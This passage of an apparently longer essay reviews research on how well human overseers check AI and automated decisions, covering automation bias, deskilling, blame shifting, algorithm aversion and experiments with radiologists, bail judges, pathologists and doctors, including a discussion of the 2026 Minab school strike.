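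### Why attention drifts from a reliable system

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed that after seeing many correct outputs, people shift their attention to tasks where it seems more useful. Checking a correct output takes attention from other work without finding anything to fix, and skipping the check usually saves time without causing harm. If an error then goes unnoticed, the overseer never learns that the habit was risky. If they do notice a failure, their attention returns, at least for a while.

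Some of Skitka's results fit this account. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map followed more of its wrong directives, with a correlation of 0.66. Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded in their review that both experts and novices are susceptible, that practice does not overcome complacency, and that instructions and training do not prevent automation bias. The last conclusion is a little too strong if "prevent" means "reduce", because Skitka's lesson on the two kinds of error reduced one kind by about a third.

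An overseer may also look straight at contrary evidence during a check without taking it in, and no one could tell this from a record of which screens they opened.

Even someone whose attention never drifted would find rare errors hard to catch, because a doubtful-looking output from a very accurate system is still probably right. Suppose an overseer has a d′ of 1.5, which means they detect errors about twice as well as the overseer in the earlier worked example. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, if they made as many correct decisions as possible, they would still accept 57% of wrong outputs from a system that errs one time in five, 89% from one that errs one time in twenty, and 99% from one that errs one time in a hundred.

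That policy gives the most correct decisions, but it is little comfort to the person whose loan the system wrongly refused.

### Losing the skill to check

Bainbridge also expected operators to lose the abilities they would need in an emergency. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. An experienced operator who has spent several years only watching may in effect be a beginner again. Yet the operator has to take over when something has gone wrong and the usual actions may not work. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time depended on skills that operators had learned under manual control and that the next generation would not have.

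Research on pilots supports part of this prediction. *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (Inside Science, 2014) covered a study by NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and his colleagues, which found that pilots who rely too much on automation can lose the thinking skills they need to adapt to unexpected situations. Their ability to fly by hand held up fairly well, although Bainbridge had expected physical skills to decay too.

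The best-known evidence from medicine concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021 to highlight suspicious growths. Doctors there used AI in some examinations but not in others. The study compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

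The study was observational, so it cannot establish that AI caused the drop, though a drop of this size in three months would be alarming if it did. There was no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The centres also carried out many more of these examinations in the later period (1,382, including those with AI), so the doctors may have been more rushed. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients, but they could have missed some. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, below the earlier rate without it. Randomised trials have generally found that such tools raise detection, so something other than lost skill, such as a change in the patients or the workload, may have lowered the detection rate in the later examinations both with and without AI.

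If the effect is real, it matters most for errors of omission. A doctor who has lost the habit of searching can still dismiss a false alarm, because the system marks the spot, but has to search unaided to find a growth that the system missed. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She added that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice at work.

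### Oversight as a reason to permit flawed systems

If overseers miss many errors, a law that depends on them could do harm by making a bad system look safe. Ben Green of the University of Michigan makes this argument about governments in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), which examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does, and so may invite token sign-offs. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it.

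Green then reviewed research on how people use algorithms and concluded that most of it suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies require. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. Judges in several parts of the United States, by contrast, often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates. The power to override an output, which the AI Act also requires, therefore does not guarantee better decisions.

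Green also objects that oversight gives governments an excuse to use faulty tools. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court acknowledged that the software was imperfect but relied on judges to use their discretion. Officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, similarly defended a tool for screening reports of child abuse and neglect, saying they expected few unintended harmful effects because staff were willing to use their own judgement. Green argues that such assurances leave the flaws in place and let vendors and agencies shift responsibility for errors to the employee who makes the final decision.

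Green proposes that an agency should have to justify in writing any use of an algorithm for a high-stakes decision. It would need evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. It would then publish this justification, and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it. An algorithm that is untrustworthy or violates fundamental rights would be rejected even if a person checked every output. The experiments that Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest for testing compliance with the AI Act could supply some of the evidence Green would require.

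The proposal seems sound even if Green's account of the evidence is too gloomy. Much of that evidence comes from courts, policing and experiments with simple prediction tools, and Green cites an evaluation in which Allegheny County's staff overrode many of their tool's errors. He also shows that governments cite human oversight when they defend these tools, but he doesn't show that they would have rejected the tools without it. The demand for evidence is probably the more valuable half of the proposal, because the public can approve a system without knowing how often its overseers fail.

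### The person who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, compares people who work with complex automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator", who takes the blame despite having had limited control.

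For example, software controls a modern aircraft for most of its time in the air, but US regulations hold the pilots responsible throughout, according to Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016). An Observer column, also called *Moral crumple zones*, applies Elish's term to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France jet and the safety driver of an Uber test car.

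In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. US accident investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, and criticised Uber for doing too little about automation complacency among its drivers. She was partly at fault, but so was Uber, which had her spend hours watching a car drive itself. Elish's concept usefully draws attention to the company's share of the blame, but it does not determine how large that share should be.

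### The school strike in Minab

A much deadlier case has raised the same questions. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe the US strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children.

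US forces were using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reported that Maven had helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Because many people work in parallel, this figure does not show how long anyone spent checking a target.

Within weeks of the strike, Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that it had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review later told Bloomberg that they blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts as well as over-reliance on AI. Erfan (2026) relayed these findings in a partisan newsletter under the headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian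 School That Killed 123 Children*, which omits the other causes. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the role of AI remains unresolved.

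Several of these accounts could be true together. If Maven recommended the school and an officer approved the strike, that was over-reliance, but automation bias was not necessarily the cause. If the officer's own satellite images were also out of date, even a careful check might have led to the same mistake. Staffing cuts could have removed the people most likely to notice the mistake. To tell these explanations apart, the public would need to know what the system displayed, what other evidence the officer had and how much time there was to examine it. Even if Petraeus is correct in believing that a human made the final decision, these questions remain open. Depending on the answers, the officer might be rightly responsible or another moral crumple zone.

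### Some errors do get caught

The main reply to the critics is that an unreliable check can still be worth having. Skitka's students corrected nearly half of the aid's errors, child welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many of their tool's mistakes, and Hart spared his patient a dangerous dose of fluid. Without an overseer, these errors would all have gone uncorrected. Even a check that lowers overall accuracy can be worthwhile if it prevents the most harmful errors.

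The critics can accept most of this. Green writes that governments should not simply abandon human oversight and depend on algorithms alone. Bainbridge expected people to remain involved, partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without them. She also explored how computers could support operators instead of replacing them. The critics oppose approving a system on the assumption that someone will catch its mistakes.

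Suppose a benefits system wrongly refuses five applicants in every hundred and its overseers catch two of those errors. Dismissing the overseers would raise the number of wrongful refusals from three to five. But an agency that approved the system because "a human reviews every case" may never have asked whether three wrongful refusals were acceptable. If they are not, it should improve the system or do without it. Bainbridge took the same position on industrial plants that can fail within seconds, before an operator can respond. She wrote that they need a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

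## The view that ignoring good AI advice is the larger loss

Critics of human oversight mostly count the errors that overseers let through, while other researchers count the right answers that people reject. This second line of research goes back to the American psychologist Paul Meehl. His 1954 book compared clinical prediction, in which an expert studies the case and forms a judgement, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines the facts using fixed weights. Both were used to predict such things as a student's grades or a prisoner's conduct on parole. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports that Meehl reviewed 20 studies and found that the formulas did better. It also cites a later analysis of 136 studies of human health and behaviour, in which formulas outperformed people by 10% on average and did better far more often than they did worse.

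If a system is more accurate than the person checking it, under-reliance can waste many correct answers. Suppose the system is right 90% of the time, and an overseer rejects 10% of its right answers and accepts 70% of its wrong ones, like the rather deferential overseer in the earlier worked example. In a hundred cases, this person rejects nine of the 90 right answers and accepts seven of the ten wrong ones. Accepting everything would leave ten errors, and ignoring the system would leave 25 if the person is right 75% of the time when working alone.

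### Why people abandon an algorithm after seeing it fail

In the first of their five experiments, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 361 people to predict how well real business students had done, using details from their applications. Some people first made 15 practice forecasts and saw the right answers, some watched a statistical model's forecasts, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether to base their cash bonus for predicting ten more students on the model's forecasts or their own. The model would have earned them $1.78 on average, and their own forecasts $1.38, but people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not.

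Across the five experiments, 741 people saw the model's forecasts next to a human's, and the model did better for 83% of them. They were still among the people least likely to bet on it. People's confidence in the model consistently fell after they saw it make mistakes, but their confidence in the human mostly did not fall after they saw the human make larger ones. The same thing happened when people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, a task on which their error was nearly twice the model's.

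A little control makes people much more willing to use a model. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) told 288 people that a model for predicting pupils' maths results missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to use its forecasts unchanged, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% when they could move each forecast by up to ten percentiles. In a later experiment, the size of the permitted change hardly mattered. The model was chosen by 71% of people who could adjust its forecasts by up to ten percentiles, 68% of those who could adjust them by up to two, and 47% of those who could not adjust them at all.

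However, the kind of control affected accuracy. In an experiment with 1,040 people, some could change ten of the model's 20 forecasts by any amount. They chose the model about as often as people who could only make small adjustments, but their final forecasts were no more accurate than those of people who could not change the model's forecasts at all. The AI Act gives overseers of high-risk systems the power to make changes of any size, which may make them more willing to use a system without improving their decisions. Limiting them to small adjustments is not always possible, because some decisions, such as whether to detain someone, are yes or no.

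### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite preference in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). In their experiments, lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The tasks included estimating a number from an image and forecasting the popularity of songs.

The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. In the 2015 experiments, people who had not seen the model make mistakes were also more confident in it than in human forecasts. Their preference changed after they watched it fail, which Logg's participants had not done.

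People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on whose judgement it would replace. In Logg's experiments, the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Dietvorst's participants similarly seemed more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves. Logg and her co-authors also found that experienced forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

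Whether people accept an algorithm's advice depends partly on the type of task, because they have beliefs about what algorithms do well. According to Dietvorst and colleagues, people tend to think that algorithms weigh information more consistently than humans but are worse at learning from mistakes and spotting exceptions. Someone with those beliefs might accept one algorithm's sales forecast but reject another's advice about an unusual patient.

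Many overseers are experts who compare the system's output with their own judgement and occasionally see the system fail, so these findings suggest that they will rely on it too little. But experts sometimes defer to a system when they shouldn't, as the airline pilots did when they shut down an engine after a false fire warning. They faced an emergency and had no forecast of their own to defend, which may be why they deferred.

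### Radiologists who give the AI too little weight

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested 227 radiologists on chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists saw an X-ray either alone or with an AI system's estimate of the probability of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. Because many chest conditions have no definitive test, the researchers scored the answers against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

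The AI agreed with the specialists more closely than 78% of the radiologists did, so most of the radiologists would have done better by copying it. When they saw the AI's estimates, they moved their own about 18% closer to them but did not become more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

To explain this, the researchers fitted a model of how radiologists combine the two sources:

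log-odds after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds before)

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds that a disease is present, and on this scale independent pieces of evidence can be added. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would have b and d both equal to one. The radiologists' values were 0.26 and 0.88, so they gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight they should have.

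They also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients, a radiologist who notices a faint shadow puts the chance at 20%, and the AI then gives 40%. Under the fitted model, the radiologist would move to about 32%. But if the AI's estimate reflects only the same shadow, it adds no new evidence and the radiologist should stay at 20%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies this double counting mathematically to work out when AI help improves or impairs decisions.

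Giving the AI too little weight would waste some of its value but could not by itself make its help harmful, whereas double counting can. The radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that disease was absent, and worse when its estimate was in the middle of the range. This only partly supports the under-reliance view, because the radiologists gave too little weight to good advice when the AI was confident but were misled by its uncertain estimates. Telling them to trust the AI more might fix the first problem but worsen the second.

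### Judges who override risk scores

Bail judges decide whether to release or detain defendants before trial. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases handled by 62 bail judges in a large US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

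These overrides are hard to check because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. But cases reached judges more or less at random within a shift, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. The researchers could therefore use the conduct of those judges' defendants to estimate roughly how all defendants below that score would behave. They could then compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge's leniency did not count as poor prediction.

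About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Following the algorithm at the same release rates would have prevented about 300 such incidents a year. An estimated 69% of judges (standard error 14 points) did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release.

The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an address in another state. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

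Judges sometimes follow the algorithm more closely for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their behaviour soon returned to normal, and misconduct hardly changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright argues that recommendations change the consequences judges face for certain decisions. For example, a judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice may expect less blame if that person commits a crime. Greater reliance may therefore reflect self-protection rather than better judgement.

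### An AI stethoscope that doctors seldom used

An AI system also does no good if nobody uses it. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 205 UK general practices either to receive AI stethoscopes and training or to carry on as usual. The device records a patient's heartbeat for 15 seconds and indicates whether there are signs of three heart conditions. After 12 months, the rate of new heart failure diagnoses in practices with the device was 0.94 times the rate in the others (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). The statistics blog StatsChat (2026) observed that this range allows for an increase of at most 2%.

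Doctors used the stethoscope for 12,725 examinations in practices with 701,933 registered patients, or about one examination for every 55 patients. If the people examined were at average risk, doubling the detection of heart failure among them would have raised total diagnoses by less than 2%. The trial is therefore good evidence that handing out the device achieved little, but weak evidence of what regular use could achieve.

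Imperial College London, whose researchers led the trial, gave more emphasis to the results for patients whom doctors examined with the AI stethoscope. Medcalf reports in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* that these patients had nearly twice as many new heart failure diagnoses as other patients and three times as many detections of irregular heart rhythms. But doctors decided whom to examine with the device and probably chose patients who already seemed unwell, so this comparison cannot show how much the device contributed.

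Kelshiker said that use declined in some practices because the stethoscope added steps and did not fit well with electronic health records. That is under-reliance but not necessarily algorithm aversion, since a doctor may trust the device and still not use it during a busy clinic. Easier software might increase these doctors' use of the device more than evidence of the algorithm's accuracy would.

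### Giving each case to the person or the AI

If people combine their own judgement with AI advice so poorly, one solution is to divide the cases between them and the AI. An organisation could run the AI on every case, let it decide those where it is confident, and send the rest to a person who decides without AI advice. Nobody could then reject the AI's most reliable outputs.

Suppose an AI system is right in 80 of 100 cases. It is confident in 60 of them and gets 57 right, but gets only 23 of the other 40 right. If a person working alone can get 30 of those 40 right, leaving the 60 confident cases to the AI and giving the rest to the person produces 87 right decisions. The overseer in the earlier worked example, who checked every output of an equally accurate system, got 78 right. The gain depends on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy and on the person doing better than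 the AI on the cases where it is unsure.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide cases between their radiologists and the AI, using cloudy areas in the lungs as the main example. They valued the radiologist's time at $10 a case and estimated from radiologists' own decisions that a false alarm is half as costly as a missed diagnosis. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost everything. If it costs enough, radiologists should take part in about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's estimate. Radiologists who combined the evidence correctly should see that estimate much more often. The proposal therefore compensates for radiologists' mistakes and would be less attractive if training could correct them.

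Only three of the more than 100 experiments in a meta-analysis of human-AI teams divided tasks between person and machine, according to Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, have since tested such a division with people who judged whether statements were true or false. When the AI was confident, people who saw its estimate were less accurate than the AI alone, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. The best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the rest along with its estimates, though hiding those estimates made no detectable difference.

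That experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. The researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, from 2026, the best policy would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. However, this fact-checking task favours automation because the participants had no special knowledge, whereas a radiologist with a patient's history has more to contribute.

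Dividing the cases also has drawbacks that average accuracy does not reflect. In the example with 60 confident cases, the AI gets three wrong and no one reviews them. In the EU, a bank that let AI refuse loans without human review when it was confident would need to rely on one of the GDPR's exceptions that allow solely automated decisions. People who receive only difficult cases may also come to judge them differently, which the radiology calculation does not account for.

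### When an override is justified

Some overseers have information that the system lacks, as Adam Hart did, and the bail study suggests that a few use such information well. About 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the others, and in similar cases. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug or alcohol problems and financial resources, which the algorithm did not use, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race.

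But the other judges could also see information that the algorithm lacked, and their overrides still made decisions worse. So the fact that an overseer might know something extra doesn't justify overrides in general. Measuring whose overrides help would be better. Judges' performance in the first half of the period predicted that in the second fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise. A court could in principle give more discretion to judges who use it well, although the estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise for this.

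An override may also serve an aim that the score does not account for. Bail judges in the study had only one lawful aim, to prevent missed court dates and new offences among the people they released, so it was reasonable to compare them with an algorithm built for that purpose. Sentencing judges may consider several aims, and their tools often cover only some of them. If a judge disregards a high risk score to get a young offender into treatment, a later arrest does not prove that the decision was a mistake.

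Average accuracy can also hide rare but severe errors. Suppose that in a hundred cases a person makes ten minor errors and a system makes five errors, one of which does 20 times as much harm as any of the others. The system is more accurate but does more than twice as much harm. Dietvorst's experiments could not capture this difference. In the business-student task, forecasts that missed by six percentiles and by sixty both earned nothing. The bail researchers checked for severe errors by weighting each type of misconduct by its social cost, and 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

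A system can also become less accurate after an organisation starts using it, for instance because the people it scores change. The bail algorithm's developers updated it several times to reflect the current population of defendants. Suppose an overseer rejects 5% of right outputs and corrects 20% of wrong ones. When the system is right 90% of the time, this check lowers accuracy to 87.5%. If the system's accuracy falls to 75%, the same check raises it to about 76%. An organisation that removed the overseer while the system was most accurate would lose this protection, and might not notice the decline unless people kept checking a random sample of the automated cases.

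## Can overseers tell right outputs from wrong ones?

The three views lead to different predictions about error detection. If informed overseers can catch errors, they should accept right outputs much more often than wrong ones. Critics of oversight expect at most a small difference, especially when a trusted system starts to fail. Researchers who worry about under-reliance expect people to catch some errors but reject too many right outputs. Only experiments in which the researchers knew which outputs were wrong can test these predictions.

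### Doctors and a system that gradually fails

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether medical professionals notice when a good system deteriorates. They had 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system, and told them that it had been 96% accurate in validation. In fact, the researchers had set its answers, which were right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of the sound on the screen came from a different recording, which gave participants an extra clue.

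Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block of ten outputs to 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI, which was right 90% of the time. The formula for the value of a check implies that they rejected between about 10% of the right outputs in that block, if nobody rejected the one wrong output, and about 21%, if everyone did. Every output in the last block was wrong, so their accuracy was the share of outputs they rejected, and their over-reliance rate was the remaining 42%.

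Participants caught errors, and in the last three blocks they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than people working without it. Half of the participants had to record their own answer before seeing the AI's, and the accuracy of those first answers did not fall significantly from block to block. Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible standards for successful oversight: the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. Participants missed the first standard in the first block and the second in the other three.

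After the study, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. An overseer who doesn't learn the true diagnosis can notice that a system is failing only by disagreeing with it more often. A doctor who is right 75% of the time alone, and whose mistakes are independent of the AI's, would disagree with it on about three recordings in the first block, four or five in the second, five in the third and seven or eight in the last. The early decline would be hard to see in so few cases, but the larger drop in the last block should have been noticeable.

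Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's answer did not help, although Schlicker and colleagues had predicted that it would. In the last block, people who did this were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Over the session, they had become less confident in their own first answers, even though those answers were no worse. The researchers tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves when they disagreed with it. Earlier experiments found that recording a judgement first reduced over-reliance, so this result does not show that the procedure never helps.

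Real systems seldom drop from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases. Everyone completed the four blocks in the same order, so tiredness could have affected the results, though the steady quality of the unaided answers suggests that the effect was small. The mismatched pictures in the last block may have confused people as well as warned them.

### Experience reduces over-reliance

The best-known earlier experiment on this question, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), suggests that experience helps. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a rating presented as an AI system's. The first ten of these ratings were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists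 gave the correct rating. The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Copying every suggestion on the 40 later mammograms would have produced 70% correct ratings. At the rates in the table, the inexperienced radiologists would have got about 62% right and the very experienced ones about 71%. Checking the suggestions therefore lowered accuracy among the inexperienced radiologists and barely changed it among the very experienced ones.

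The radiologists never rated the mammograms without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how many of these mistakes they would have made anyway. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder than the rest. Because BI-RADS has several categories, a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong rating.

Experience made a similar difference in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels on brain scans. Among the scans that triggered a false alarm from the AI, inexperienced readers judged 63% unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with it. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63% both times. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings. Schlicker and colleagues found no effect of experience, but only 11 of their participants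 were experienced doctors.

### When the AI misses a cancer

Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham included the unaided comparison that the 2023 experiment lacked. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten professional mammogram readers examined the same images twice, first without AI and then six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The tool was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases in the final set.

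In 14 cases the tool had missed a cancer. The typical reader found 71% of these cancers without the tool but only 39% with it. In another 14 cases the tool had marked healthy tissue. Readers correctly cleared 21% of these cases without the tool and 39% with it. Readers with the tool were therefore less inclined to suspect cancer in both kinds of case, even when it had marked something, so they were not simply following the AI.

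A possible reason is that the tool gave each marked area a score. On one healthy mammogram it marked three areas, with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on that image when working alone, but only two did with the AI. A low score may reassure a reader about a spot that would otherwise look worrying, and an unmarked image may reassure them even more. Skitka's students made the same error of omission when their flight aid gave no alert.

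Eye tracking showed that readers examined the missed cancers a little less closely with the tool, at 0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47 without it. That difference seems too small to explain a drop of 32 percentage points, so some readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it.

An AI tool can improve radiologists' average performance while making its own errors harder for them to catch. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* reports that radiologists reading 150 mammograms distinguished cancer from healthy tissue better with AI support.

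### Small errors near a threshold

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 28 expert pathologists used a working AI system that made real mistakes. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the AI's estimate shown. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum that one type of DNA test needs.

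With unlimited time, the experts' mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 when they used the AI. But the smaller average error did not guarantee better decisions at the 25% threshold. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side of the threshold, while in 29, an expert who had been wrong followed it to the right side.

The 7% is a share of all the estimates, including the many for which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, which is partly why it looks small beside the failures of the radiologists. If the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold for five of the 20 images, 140 estimates came with a wrong output, and 38 would be 27% of those. But the AI may not have caused all 38. An expert who estimates 26% one day may estimate 24% two weeks later without any help, and nobody in the experiment repeated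 the task unaided to show how often this happens.

For half of the images, the experts had only ten seconds. They followed the AI to a wrong answer 19 times with this limit and 19 times without it. Their average error in those cases was 28 percentage points with the limit and 19 without it, but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance. There is better evidence that time pressure increased reliance in general. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), the experts' average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

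### Doctors who could see the results

The doctors in these experiments had to judge each output without finding out whether it was right. Overseers might do better if they could see what happened to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026, *PLOS Digital Health*) reports two experiments that gave doctors this chance.

In the first, 105 doctors treated 60 fictional patients who had an invented disease. An AI system labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors saw the result after every decision, but they still gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of those labelled barely sensitive. They then rated its effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51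 for the second, when the right answer was 50 for both.

In the second experiment, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Another 118 doctors gave it to 78% of the "high" group and 37% of the "low" group. They rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47 respectively, although the correct rating was zero.

Doctors who followed the labels also saw less evidence against those labels. In the first experiment, they left only about three of the 30 "high" patients untreated, so they had little chance to see how such patients did without the drug. But a lack of untreated patients doesn't explain the results of the second experiment, in which they left about 19 of the "low" patients untreated. Around 13 of those would have recovered anyway, which should have made the doctors doubt the drug.

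Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to a label may be sensible when a doctor knows nothing else about a disease. They had not told the doctors whether anyone had validated the system, and many doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. That could excuse the early decisions, but it is a weaker excuse for the ratings at the end, after the doctors had seen 60 results.

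### Accepting more without detecting more

An experiment with lay people provides every number needed for the accuracy formula. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars to judge whether the prices in real adverts were reasonable or too high. Three car experts had established the right answers. Each person saw 16 cars and received advice from an AI system on each one. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time.

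Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of cases. In 20.8% of all cases they overrode right advice, and in 9.7% they overrode wrong advice. Their final accuracy was therefore

75% − 20.8% + 9.7% = 63.9%

Their under-reliance rate was 20.8/75, or 28%, and their over-reliance rate was 15.3/25, or 61%. This gives a d′ of about 0.31, compared with 0.76 for the overseer in the earlier example. They had some ability to detect errors, since rejecting the same share of outputs at random would have made them only about 60% accurate. But they caught so few errors that the check would lower accuracy if they rejected more than 13% of the right outputs.

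Mishra and colleagues also tried to help people judge the advice. The AI had assessed each car's price from the photographs alone, from the written specifications alone, and from both together. Some participants saw only the combined assessment, while others also saw the two separate assessments, a written explanation, or both. The last two columns of the table give error detection and the criterion c, both calculated from the published rates. The criterion becomes more negative as people accept more outputs.

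| What participants saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Final accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict only | 68% | 56% | 61.8% | 0.31 | −0.31 |
| With separate assessments | 72% | 64% | 63.1% | 0.24 | −0.47 |
| With an explanation | 72% | 60% | 63.9% | 0.33 | −0.42 |
| With both | 77% | 65% | 66.9% | 0.38 | −0.56 |

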